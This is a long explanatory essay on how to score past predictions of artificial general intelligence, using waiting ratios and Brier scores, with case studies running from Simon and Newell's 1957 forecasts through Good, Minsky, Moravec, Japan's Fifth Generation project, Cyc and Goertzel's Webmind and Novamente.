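Altman has moved away from the term "AGI". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes how he wrote confidently in January 2025 about how to build AGI, but by that August was saying the term was not useful. Around the time of Astra's release, he called it "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He may well be right, but the dates he predicted for AGI earlier still count. A grader should use the threshold the speaker had in mind when making the claim or, if that is unclear, report a score for each plausible threshold.

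The AGI Society, which supports the field's research conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the release. The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It compares Astra's results with tests proposed since 1950. For Turing's imitation game, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models, and it reports that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

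The strongest result in the comparison is on ARC-AGI-3, in which a program explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software connecting it to the test and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. On 96 percent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Walsh objects that the test covers only fluid intelligence and the ability to adapt. The 37-point gap between the two scores is also a reason not to read either as a measure of general ability.

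The AGI Society also separates what one system can do from what several can do together. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. This is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found the proof itself. A claim about "a machine" comes true only if one machine does everything the claim describes.

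Johnson told Information Age that Astra had not achieved AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. Strictly, though, without such a definition no one can say either that Astra is AGI or that it isn't. Huxiu goes further and argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, since a real arrival would end it. But people who hold different thresholds could keep disagreeing whatever machines can do.

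People move the threshold for AGI in both directions. Musser recalls that after each advance, such as a program that beat people at chess or Go, the field used to redraw the boundary to keep machines outside it, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. Forrester accuses critics of still moving it outwards. Marcus helped to write one definition of AGI, then made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, that lists ten tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. However, Marcus and Brundage wrote down their tasks in advance, which neither Brockman nor Huang had done.

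### The waiting ratio

Once a grader has fixed the threshold, they can express the size of a miss as a waiting ratio, which is the number of years that passed divided by the number the speaker predicted. If someone said in 1990 that something would take 10 years and it took 25, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the predicted date was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late.

Unlike a plain count of years, the ratio takes the length of the forecast into account. Being five years out is a bad miss for a two-year forecast but a good result for a fifty-year one. However, the ratio exaggerates misses on very short forecasts. Someone who says "next year" and waits five years gets a ratio of 5, while someone who says "twenty years" and waits 24 gets 1.2, though both were four years late. It therefore makes sense to record the number of years as well.

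Deadlines need slightly different treatment, because if the speaker said "within ten years" and the event came after six, the ratio is 0.6 but the claim was true. Ratios also don't average well. If one claim was four times too early (a ratio of 4) and another was four times too late (0.25), their ordinary average is about 2.1, which makes the pair look biased towards early dates. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, because this method gives equal weight to both errors. Using the median also avoids most of the problem.

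On three of the four thresholds the event hasn't happened, so we know only a lower bound for the ratio. If someone said in 2006 that AGI would take ten years, then by 2026 the ratio is at least 2, and it will keep rising until AGI arrives. Leaving such claims out would remove the worst misses from the record, and treating 2 as the final figure would understate them. A median is often still informative when some ratios are only lower bounds. For example, if five ratios are 0.9, 1.4, above 2, above 3 and above 5, the median must be above 2.

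A claim is open until its date passes or its event occurs, and it should stay out of the count while it is open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard, follows this rule. As of August 2026, it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses, for a success rate of 20 percent. Depending on how the other seven turn out, the final rate could be anywhere from 8 to 67 percent. Forecasts with short deadlines come due first, so if the boldest forecasters choose the shortest deadlines, an early scorecard will look worse than the finished one.

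A conditional claim counts only if its condition is met. If a researcher says "ten years, given $50 million" and never gets the money, the claim is void, neither a hit nor a miss. If the money arrives five years later, the ten years start then. If only half the money arrives, the grader has to judge whether the condition was met, and the researcher could blame a missed prediction on the shortfall. If the researcher also predicted that the money would come and it didn't, the grader can count that as a separate miss.

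### Claims with stated probabilities

A ratio measures how far off a date was but not how sure the speaker was of it. Muehlhauser's 2019 review found that long-range forecasters rarely stated their confidence as a number and relied on words like "possibly" and "likely", which people use to mean very different odds.

The usual measure for claims that come with a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average of (p − o)² over all of a person's forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

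One of the two imaginary skeptics of 1970 gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2000 and scores 0.01. The other gave it no chance and scores 0. An insider who said 90 percent would score 0.81. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 get about 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible result of 1.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

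The Brier score has limits that matter for AGI predictions. Scores on different questions aren't comparable. Muehlhauser notes that someone who forecasts sports or the weather may score better than someone who forecasts new social movements simply because the questions are easier. Most insiders also gave no probability. Reading "machines will be capable" as 100 percent would be unfair to Simon, who probably meant something less, so it is better to leave such claims unscored than to invent a probability.

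### "Not before" and "never"

The same procedure applies to skeptics' claims. If someone said in 2010 that AGI would not exist before 2050, the claim is open until 2050 unless AGI arrives first. An arrival in 2030 would make the claim false, with a waiting ratio of 20/40, or 0.5. An arrival in 2060 would give a ratio of 1.25, but the claim would still be true, because "not before" allows a late arrival just as "within" allows an early one.

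Saying "never" amounts to predicting an infinite wait. If AGI arrives, the ratio of actual to predicted wait is zero, however long it took. If AGI doesn't arrive, the prediction stays open forever, because no date can confirm it. To compare such a skeptic with an insider, a grader can pick a year and score both on whether AGI arrives by then. Someone who says "never" gives AGI a zero chance of arriving by any date, and so earns a perfect Brier score on each date that passes without it. A grader who especially wants to discourage false certainty might prefer the logarithmic score, another common measure, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives no chance to something that then happens.

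Insiders and skeptics must be judged by the same threshold. If convincing conversation counts as success for an insider who predicted AGI by 2025, it must also count as failure for a skeptic who said AGI would never come. An insider's date can be proved wrong before AGI arrives, but a skeptic's can be proved wrong only when it does. For the three thresholds that machines haven't reached, a count made in 2026 can therefore include many insiders who were too early and no skeptics who were too late, even if some skeptics' dates will prove too late.

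### Simon and Newell's four forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) printed the speech a few months later as joint work, so it counts as one entry on a list, under both names. The speech contained four forecasts, each for the next ten years. None is about AGI, but they are specific enough to try the method on. The dates below seem the easiest to defend, and the ratios use 1957 as the starting year.

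| Forecast for 1967 | Date | Waiting ratio | Other defensible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1997 | 4.0 | Void, if only the official title counts |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1996 | 3.9 | 1976 (1.9) or 2026 (6.9) |
| A computer writes music that critics value highly | 1997 | 4.0 | 1957 (0) or not yet (above 6.9) |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs | Not yet | Above 6.9 | No clear date |

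In 1957, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. But Kasparov's title was not at stake, and the championship is for human players, so a strict grader could say that the exception applies and the claim is void. Most people would say that Simon and Newell meant beating the champion. A chess expert quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at the forecast when he heard of it, because he "knew too much about chess". He was right to doubt the ten years, though he misdates the speech to 1956, which would raise the ratio of actual to predicted time from 4 to 4.1.

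The date when the theorem prediction came true depends on how much of the work the machine has to do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The theorem was important and new, but the two mathematicians had devised the argument. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found, by itself, a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Few mathematicians would call that result a landmark, but the Navier–Stokes solution of 2026 was undeniably one. A grader who takes "important" seriously will choose 2026, and one who insists that the machine must also think of the question may decide that the prediction has not yet come true.

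The music forecast was arguably true when Simon made it, because he mentioned in the same speech that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was composing music that "a competent judge" found aesthetically interesting. But the forecast required critics to find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music, and one judge's interest falls well short of that. It would also be odd for a ten-year forecast to describe something that had already happened. In 1997 listeners at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a music theorist and another by a program that the composer David Cope had written, and they mistook the program's piece for the real Bach. That is better evidence, but the listeners weren't critics, and the program was imitating a composer whose value was already established. Someone who wants critics to admire a machine's own style could reasonably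 say that the forecast hasn't come true yet.

Whether the psychology forecast came true depends on which wording is graded. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes it as saying that most theories would take the form "of computer programs, or of qualitative statements". On that wording it was true at once, since nearly every psychological theory consists of qualitative statements. The printed speech continues with the words "about the characteristics of computer programs", which makes the forecast much harder to meet. Newell spent his career on the idea. National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes his work on simulating the mind from 1955 onwards, much of which went into overcoming the inflexibility of the early programs. Many psychologists did come to describe thinking as information processing, and a generous grader might count some of that. But checking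 the claim about "most theories" would require a count that nobody has made, and most theories of personality or child development, for example, are plainly not about programs.

Three of the preferred ratios are close to 4, but this agreement is less impressive than it looks because another reasonable choice would change the theorem's ratio to 1.9 or 6.9. The yes-or-no verdict depends much less on such choices. By November 1967 computers had met none of the forecasts, unless the ILLIAC's music counts. Graders can therefore be fairly sure that Simon and Newell were too early, but much less sure by how much.

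The ratio for chess also doesn't carry over to AGI. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the period by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue won without coming close to that core. In the one sentence of his speech about general ability, Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no number of years, so this prediction has no waiting ratio.

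## Claims by the field's founders and the large programmes, 1959 to 1995

Simon gave no date for general ability in his 1957 speech, but I. J. Good gave one in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. Good worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service and was not building a machine himself. IBM printed the lecture in June 1959, so it appears under 1959 in later lists.

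### Good's four dates

Good's (1959) lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, was mostly about the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, wanted to train by reward instead of programming step by step. Near the end, Good discussed how much money such work deserved, which he thought depended on its chances of success. He guessed that success would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within the next hundred. He saw an obstacle in the huge number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion by the estimate he used. In the work's favour, he said that electronic parts might be cheap and a million times as fast as neurons within ten years, and that engineers could select designs intelligently, whereas evolution had been "extremely wasteful and blind". These considerations are sensible, but none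 of them yields a number of years, and Good called the figure a guess.

I. J. Good's guess was about a "really useful" artificial brain, which was close to the ultraintelligent machine he defined in 1965, though the phrase sounds less demanding. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a critical size. In his account, a good enough machine could then design a better one, and people would no longer need to work.

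Good's lecture put the date twenty years away, in December 1978, and four years later, in 1962, he still named 1978. His cost estimate had risen, however. He had supposed $100 million in the lecture, and Muehlhauser quotes the 1962 figure as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0, which is about $500 million with a factor of ten either way. By then Good had also worked out a route. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably go from there to a baby at many times the expense, and then to "the baby Newton and better" for a little more.

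*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the source that later writers quote most. In it, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. This can be consistent with his earlier date of 1978, because a person who expects something in 1978 can also say that it will probably happen by 2000. Good's phrase gives only a vague probability. It covers both 55 percent and 95 percent, and a failed prediction has a Brier score of 0.30 at the first and 0.90 at the second.

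The larger change came five years later, in Good's next article, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). He expected the machine "within a few decades" in the abstract and gave an estimate of 1994, plus or minus ten years, in the text. His date had moved 16 years later between 1962 and 1970, twice the rate of someone who always says "twenty years from now". He was right to revise it, because half of his original schedule had passed and nobody had built the lizard, but even the late end of his new range, 2004, was too early.

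Good was much better at predicting what the machine would be like. In 1965 he expected it to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in the 1958 lecture he had favoured networks with partly random connections, working alongside an ordinary computer. Today's language models are very large artificial neural networks whose connections start with random strengths. For decades most of the field preferred hand-written rules, so Good's judgement about methods was unusually good, but his dates were about as far off as those of people who backed rules.

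### Minsky and McCarthy

Marvin Minsky was building the programs he made predictions about. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view. Minsky died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but that doesn't make his statement false. He said only that it was possible, and some of the people he included in "our" may still be alive.

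By 1967 he was "convinced", and a lifetime had become a generation. He pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, handled non-numerical mathematics and dealt with some ordinary language, and he expected that few areas of intellect would soon lie beyond them. So in the years when Good was about to push his date back, Minsky was bringing his forward and dropping his hedge. (The three to eight years that Darrach attributed to him in 1970 would continue the trend, but Minsky denied having said it.)

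The record for John McCarthy contains a goal but no forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy started an AI project at Stanford in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of full machine intelligence within ten years. Moravec was 14 in 1963, so he must have learned of the goal later, and McCarthy could have set it while giving it only a modest chance of success. But McCarthy probably was optimistic at the time. At a conference in 2006 he recalled that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought", and Muehlhauser guesses that his early expectations resembled Simon's and Minsky's.

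| Claim | Wording | Threshold | Date implied | Waiting ratio by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1958 | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | A machine good enough to design better ones | 1978 | Above 3.4, or void if nobody succeeds by 2058 |
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | Machines that can take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Above 4.0 |
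| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not", "within the twentieth century" | Far beyond any person at every intellectual activity | By 2000 | Above 1.7 |
| Good, 1970 | "c. 1994 ± 10" | As in 1965 | 1994 | Above 2.3 |
| Minsky, 1961 | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Better than people in general intelligence | None | Unscored, because of "may" |
| Minsky, 1967 | "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | Nearly all intellectual work | 1992 to 1997 | Above 1.9 or 2.3, for a generation of 30 or 25 years |
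| McCarthy, 1963 | "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade" | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Unscored, because it is a second-hand report of an aim |

The figure for Simon's 1960 prediction about "any work that a man can do", calculated the same way, would be above 3.3. All these figures are lower bounds.

Arguments about thresholds make little difference here. If a generous grader counted the chatbots of 2023 as "really useful" artificial brains, Good's first ratio would be 65 divided by 20, or about 3.3, instead of above 3.4. A dispute over the last few years hardly changes the result for a prediction that is almost fifty years overdue, but it can decide the verdict on one made in 2013.

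The ratios for 1965 and 1970 look better than the earlier ones partly because Good allowed more time. If an ultraintelligent machine arrived in 2030, the ratio would be 4.3 for his 1962 guess and 2.5 for his 1970 guess.

### What the other researchers thought in 1972

The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists is the best check on whether the founders' views were typical of their field. Donald Michie, of Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence, reported the results in his 1973 Nature article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Adult human-level machines were expected within 20 years by 27 percent of respondents, in 20 to 50 years by 32 percent, and in more than 50 years by 42 percent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding).

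The first group's deadline passed in 1992, so they were too early by any threshold. The second group's deadline passed in 2022. They were too early for AGI, and slightly too early even for a machine whose conversation passes for human, which arrived between 2023 and 2025. Events have not contradicted the 42 percent. If the answers in the second group were spread evenly, the median respondent expected human-level machines in about 2014, a wait of 42 years. That gives a ratio above 1.2, compared with more than 2.3 for Good's estimate, made two years earlier.

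So most of the respondents were also too early, but by a smaller factor than the field's famous figures. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* points out that Michie's article gives few details of the poll's method, and that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents also didn't state how confident they were, so someone who thought "more than 50 years" only slightly likelier than the alternatives counts the same as someone who was certain.

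All six pre-1980 predictions that AI Impacts collected gave shorter waits for AGI than the whole collection's median of 30 years. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since if each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so once in 64 times. This calculation assumes the predictions were independent, which is doubtful because Simon, Minsky and McCarthy had all attended the same summer workshop.

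Governments had also heard more cautious estimates. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported that an Air Force study group estimated it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking "of military significance". He expected people and computers to work best in partnership for about 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

### Why researchers stopped giving dates

After about 1973, predictions that gave a date for AGI almost disappeared. MIRI's search found three from the years between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extended the trend in computing power until it reached an estimate of the brain's, so they depended little on what AI programs could do at the time.

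The search missed some predictions. McCarthy's "five to 500 years" dates from 1977. In 1984 Nils Nilsson wrote in AI Magazine that many AI scientists thought machines were bound to match the human mind and then overtake it, "if not in twenty years, then surely in fifty". The fifty years end in 2034, so the claim could still prove true. Nilsson was describing a common belief, which suggests that researchers had stopped publishing dates but still hoped for fairly early success.

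His readers were less sure. In *AI's Impact on Employment* (1985), a set of letters to the magazine, Robert Park of Ohio reported that his friends typically responded to the sentence by saying that AI researchers had been "watching too much television". Park himself thought a machine would probably never be able to master a language just by listening and observing, as small children do. Nilsson replied that he wouldn't want to bet on technical difficulty being a permanent barrier. Language models have since mastered language, but from text containing far more words than any child hears, so Park could still defend his prediction as literally worded, though not much of the broader doubt behind it.

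Lack of money can't be the whole reason researchers did not promise AGI in this period. The Lighthill report and American funding cuts came at the right time to explain the silence, but Nilsson, in his history of the field, calls the decade from 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes". By his account, the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

One reason was that researchers knew the work had turned out to be hard. When Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, arrived at MIT as a freshman in 1974, its AI laboratory was growing explosively. By the time he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the methods behind the simple demonstrations didn't seem to work on larger problems. Many researchers moved to expert systems, which they could sell on their present usefulness without predicting when AGI would arrive. The first commercial success, a program called R1 that configured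 computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Old predictions had also become embarrassing. A quarter of a century after Simon and Newell's article, a critic in The New York Review of Books answered an ambitious new claim by quoting their old one, and remarked that seasoned observers had learned to see through "the foggy language of the computer enthusiasts". Patrick Winston, who ran the MIT laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had once been locked into "ever-increasing exaggeration" because funding was so hard to get. He feared that romantic expectations would lead to another disappointment. When McDermott opened the 1984 panel that gave "AI winter" its name, he said the unease was strongest among people who had been in the field for more than four years.

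This counts in the insiders' favour, because they noticed the failure and became more careful. But we can't score insiders who learned not to give dates, so we can learn little from the list of claims about what experienced researchers believed during these twenty years.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments and companies continued to set dates, but for large programmes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classes statements of this kind as plans, meaning conditional predictions that anyone who follows a given scheme will reach a given goal. If nobody funds a plan, its prediction goes untested. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American project Cyc are good tests because both were funded and followed their schemes.

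Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and opened a research institute for it, ICOT, the next spring. The project was to last ten years. Its name meant that its computers would follow four earlier generations, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips.

The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules rather than a sequence of instructions, and the machine derives what follows from them. Given a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out who their grandparents are. The planners wanted hardware that could make between 100 million and a billion of these logical inferences per second by running many processors at once. Machines of the time managed perhaps 100,000. They hoped to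 use this hardware to run programs that would understand speech, answer questions in specialised fields and translate between languages. For translation, they aimed for 90 percent accuracy with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, with people correcting the rest.

ICOT delivered most of the hardware. By 1992 it had designed a family of parallel machines, the largest of which had 512 processors and could exceed 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range. It had also written an operating system and a programming language for them, and demonstrated programs for legal reasoning and protein analysis. It never achieved its goals for translation and conversation. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few companies wanted a special machine for logic. The project had cost about $400 million, and the ministry offered its software to anyone who wanted it.

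Nobody defined what 90 percent accuracy meant, so it is hard to say when the translation target was met. If the neural translation systems that went into wide use in 2016 count, the target took 35 years instead of 10, or 3.5 times as long as predicted. Their developers trained networks on millions of translated sentences and used no logic programming. The goal was reachable, but not by ICOT's plan, so a listener in 1981 who rightly doubted the method could still have been wrong to conclude that the goal was out of reach.

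The project's official targets were for inference speed, vocabulary and accuracy, and a machine could have met all of them without being able to learn bookkeeping. It is therefore unfair to list the project among the failed promises of AGI, as often happens. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook that calls it a plan "to build intelligent computers", and enthusiastic press coverage went further. The official claims were narrower, and the project nearly met those for hardware but clearly missed those for language.

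### Cyc

American companies responded to Japan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in Austin, Texas. Douglas Lenat moved there from Stanford in 1984 to start Cyc, which he planned as a ten-year project.

Lenat thought expert systems broke down outside their specialities because they had no common sense. He liked to give the example of a medical program that would diagnose measles when someone described a rusty old car to it, because it had rules about spots but none about what a car is. Lenat proposed to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as the fact that people stop buying things once they are dead. His staff would enter this knowledge by hand in a formal language, and a program would use logic to draw conclusions from it.

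Entering knowledge by hand was only the first stage. Lenat expected that in the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to understand ordinary text and learn the rest mainly by reading, with people helping where it got stuck. In a later stage, it would make discoveries beyond what people knew. That last stage would be something like AGI, but the mid-1990s date was for learning by reading, which was a step towards it.

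In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 1990 he and his colleagues were writing of a knowledge base of around 100 million statements. In 1995 he reported that the team had put in about 100 person-years and entered about a million statements by hand, covering some 100,000 concepts. Rules and statements aren't quite the same unit, but Cyc had roughly four times as many entries as the 1986 estimate called for, at less than a third of the labour, and it still couldn't teach itself by reading. Lenat had misjudged how much knowledge was enough, or whether knowledge in that form would ever be enough, rather than how fast his staff could work, and the project's progress figures would not have revealed that error.

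Lenat turned Cyc into a company in the mid-1990s and kept adding to it until he died in 2023. By then it held tens of millions of statements and had found some commercial and government customers. Cyc never reached the crossover, so its ratio is above 4.2. The first program to pick up broad everyday knowledge from text was probably GPT-3 in 2020. Counting that as the crossover gives a ratio of 3.6, though, as with translation, the success came from a method the planners weren't using.

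### Moravec's two forecasts

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, asked when a computer would be as powerful as a brain, rather than how clever programs were becoming.

He started with the retina, which finds edges and movement in an image, a job that robot-vision programs could already imitate. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to match it. He took the whole brain to be equivalent to about 10,000 retinas, which gave 10 trillion calculations per second. Extending the long-run fall in the price of computing, he concluded that a machine of that power would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. These figures imply that the price halves about every eighteen months.

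Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a supercomputer that performed 10 trillion operations per second and cost about $5 million. This took 15 years, where Moravec had allowed 22, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 0.7. Microsoft's Xbox games console reached 12 trillion operations per second in 2020 for $499, ten years ahead of his date for the personal computer. Both machines reach these speeds only on suitable arithmetic, so a strict grader might count them as slower. But even dividing their speeds by ten would add only about five years at Moravec's rate of improvement, and the supercomputer would still have arrived before his date of 2010.

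A test from Armstrong and colleagues helps to explain this success. They ask whether the model behind a forecast would still have held if history had gone a little differently. They find it hard to think of a plausible change that would have broken Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, short of the collapse of technological civilisation or perhaps of the free market. Moravec's hardware dates rested on a trend of that kind. Good and Minsky had no trend to extend, so they relied on their own judgement of how hard the remaining problems were.

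Moravec forecast ability separately, writing in the same book that he believed robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. That means by 2038, so the claim is still open. Its threshold is also demanding, because the machines must have bodies and be common. Recording Moravec as having predicted AGI for 2010 combines the date of one forecast with the event of the other, and turns an open claim into a failure with a ratio above 1.7.

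Moravec believed that ability would follow once the hardware was cheap enough, but he had no trend to support this. Computers have matched the speed he estimated for the human brain since 2003, and more than twenty years later there is still no AGI. His estimate may have been too low, since nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity a computer has to imitate. He also estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, and developers have to produce one first. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 trillion trillion operations, which would have taken Moravec's $10 million machine more than 60,000 years.

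## Claims by projects set up to build AGI, 1997 to 2019

Moravec based his forecast of human-level machines on the falling price of computing. The small projects that set out to build AGI from the late 1990s based their predictions much more on their founders' confidence in their own designs. Most of their predicted dates were also conditional on funding, which makes them harder to score than Good's or Minsky's.

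### Webmind

Ben Goertzel had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science at universities before he and five others founded Webmind in 1997. He told the company's story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), an essay he wrote a week after Webmind closed. The founders aimed to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program".

Goertzel's design treated a mind as a population of small programs, or agents, that interact constantly. Some agents searched for loose associations between ideas, which the reasoning agents used to select what to process next. Others formed new concepts by a process that imitated natural selection, and the reasoning agents then evaluated the results. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge once enough agents were running together on enough computers.

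Webmind's first money came from a co-founder's family and was enough for a few months. A column in the Wall Street Journal then attracted private investors, and venture capital followed in early 1999. One venture capitalist pitched Webmind to his contacts as a "cocktail party investment", saying they would end up with either a thinking machine or a good story about a swindle. At one point the company employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. The team working on the AI reached 50.

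The team twice thought it was almost there. In 1999 the reasoning, language and learning modules began to work together, but the growing complexity strained the code so badly that the Brazilian office had to rewrite the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 the team had rewritten nearly all the code and was ready to start teaching the system, which Goertzel thought of as a baby. The version they completed in early 2001 was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and finding good values for them would take many experiments, which the system was too slow to run.

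By then the technology market was collapsing. An overseas media company that had agreed to invest withdrew after eight months of negotiation. Part of the replacement funding then fell through, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel called the lost investment bad luck, but he also blamed the company's marketing, its sales methods and its failure to build an attractive product from parts of the research. He conceded that the business would have succeeded if a year's work had produced a program capable of human-level conversation by early 1999. But he didn't think the research could have gone faster, and he wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start. He considered the AI three quarters finished.

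A less sympathetic reader could conclude from the same facts that an estimate that the work was three quarters done had to leave out the problems the team hadn't yet found. Webmind had three years of funding and a large team, but by the end nobody could seriously begin to teach its system. Each time the team solved the problems it knew about, it found others it hadn't foreseen.

Goertzel published a new forecast the same month in *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001). He wrote that the remaining team could complete a first version within 18 to 24 months if it found funding. He expected this version to hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, but to be "significantly stupider than humans overall". A version that could compete with people "may" follow within a couple of years, and a dramatically smarter one would "probably" follow within a few more.

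If "a couple" means two and "a few" means three, the dates are 2003, 2005 and 2008. The earliest probable year for AGI in Goertzel's prediction is 2008, because "may" doesn't commit him to better than even odds for 2005. Someone looking for a single predicted year would probably write down 2005 instead.

The main objection to his plan was that nobody might be able to find a working design for a mind except by copying the brain closely or repeating evolution. He called this objection serious but believed that he and his colleagues had overcome it by combining clues from psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy. The forecast's credibility depended mostly on that belief, and Webmind had not yet produced a system that could test it.

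Some of Goertzel's former employees were even more optimistic. One went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone in his apartment, which he said would take three months. Another planned to build his while wandering around Europe and expected it to take years. Goertzel doesn't name them, so neither prediction belongs on a list of public claims. The first prediction would have a waiting ratio of about 100 by now, which shows how the ratio exaggerates misses on very short forecasts.

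### Novamente and the funding condition

Goertzel and some of the Webmind team started again with a new program called Novamente. By June 2006 they were looking for investors. According to a summary of their project plan, Novamente would have human-level AI in six years "with proper funding". This wording is third-hand, since it comes from a post on a cyberpunk blog, *AI Coming to a Computer Near You in 2014!* (SFAM, 2006), which quotes the summary from another site.

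The plan had stages that an investor could have checked. An artificial infant would be acting in a simulated world by 2006 or 2007, and the equivalent of a young child would follow by 2009 at the latest. By 2014 at the latest, the AI would reason abstractly and communicate in complex English. The blog's headline gave the 2014 date but left out the funding condition.

Also in 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The Singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people begin to improve themselves and change the world very quickly. Three years later, The New Atlantis (2009) reported live from a conference where he said he had only seven years left, adding that the original figure was ten years if people really tried. He had therefore kept the deadline at 2016, although people who make such predictions often start another ten years. He ended the talk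 by asking for money and programmers.

Between those talks, Goertzel (2007) said in an address printed in a transhumanist journal that powerful AGI could "quite possibly" exist by 2020, given a concerted effort to fund the field. He admitted that he was taking the number "not quite out of a hat" and that it had a nice ring to it. He said his own project could succeed in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He thought engineers who set out to copy the human brain would need until about 2040.

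He also said that Novamente had been a spare-time project since 2001 and had only that year acquired three full-time staff, who were teaching it to play fetch in a simulated world and to remember that a hidden object still exists. He put the program at perhaps 40 percent complete. Webmind's system had been three quarters finished six years before. The drop from 75 to 40 percent is a reason to distrust such estimates when nobody has ever finished an AGI, though it doesn't show lost progress, because Novamente was a different program.

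| Claim | Human-level AI by | Condition | Waiting ratio by the end of 2026, ignoring the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001, Webmind's remaining team | 2005 ("may") or 2008 ("probably") | The team finds funding | Above 6.2 or 3.5 |
| June 2006, Novamente's plan | 2012 | "Proper funding" | Above 3.3 |
| 2006, talk | 2016 | People really try | Above 2.0 |
| Early 2007, Novamente | 2012 | Enough funding, and everything goes right | Above 3.8 |
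| Early 2007, the whole field | 2020 ("quite possibly") | A concerted effort to fund AGI | Above 1.4 |
| 2009, talk | 2016 | As in 2006 | Above 2.4 |

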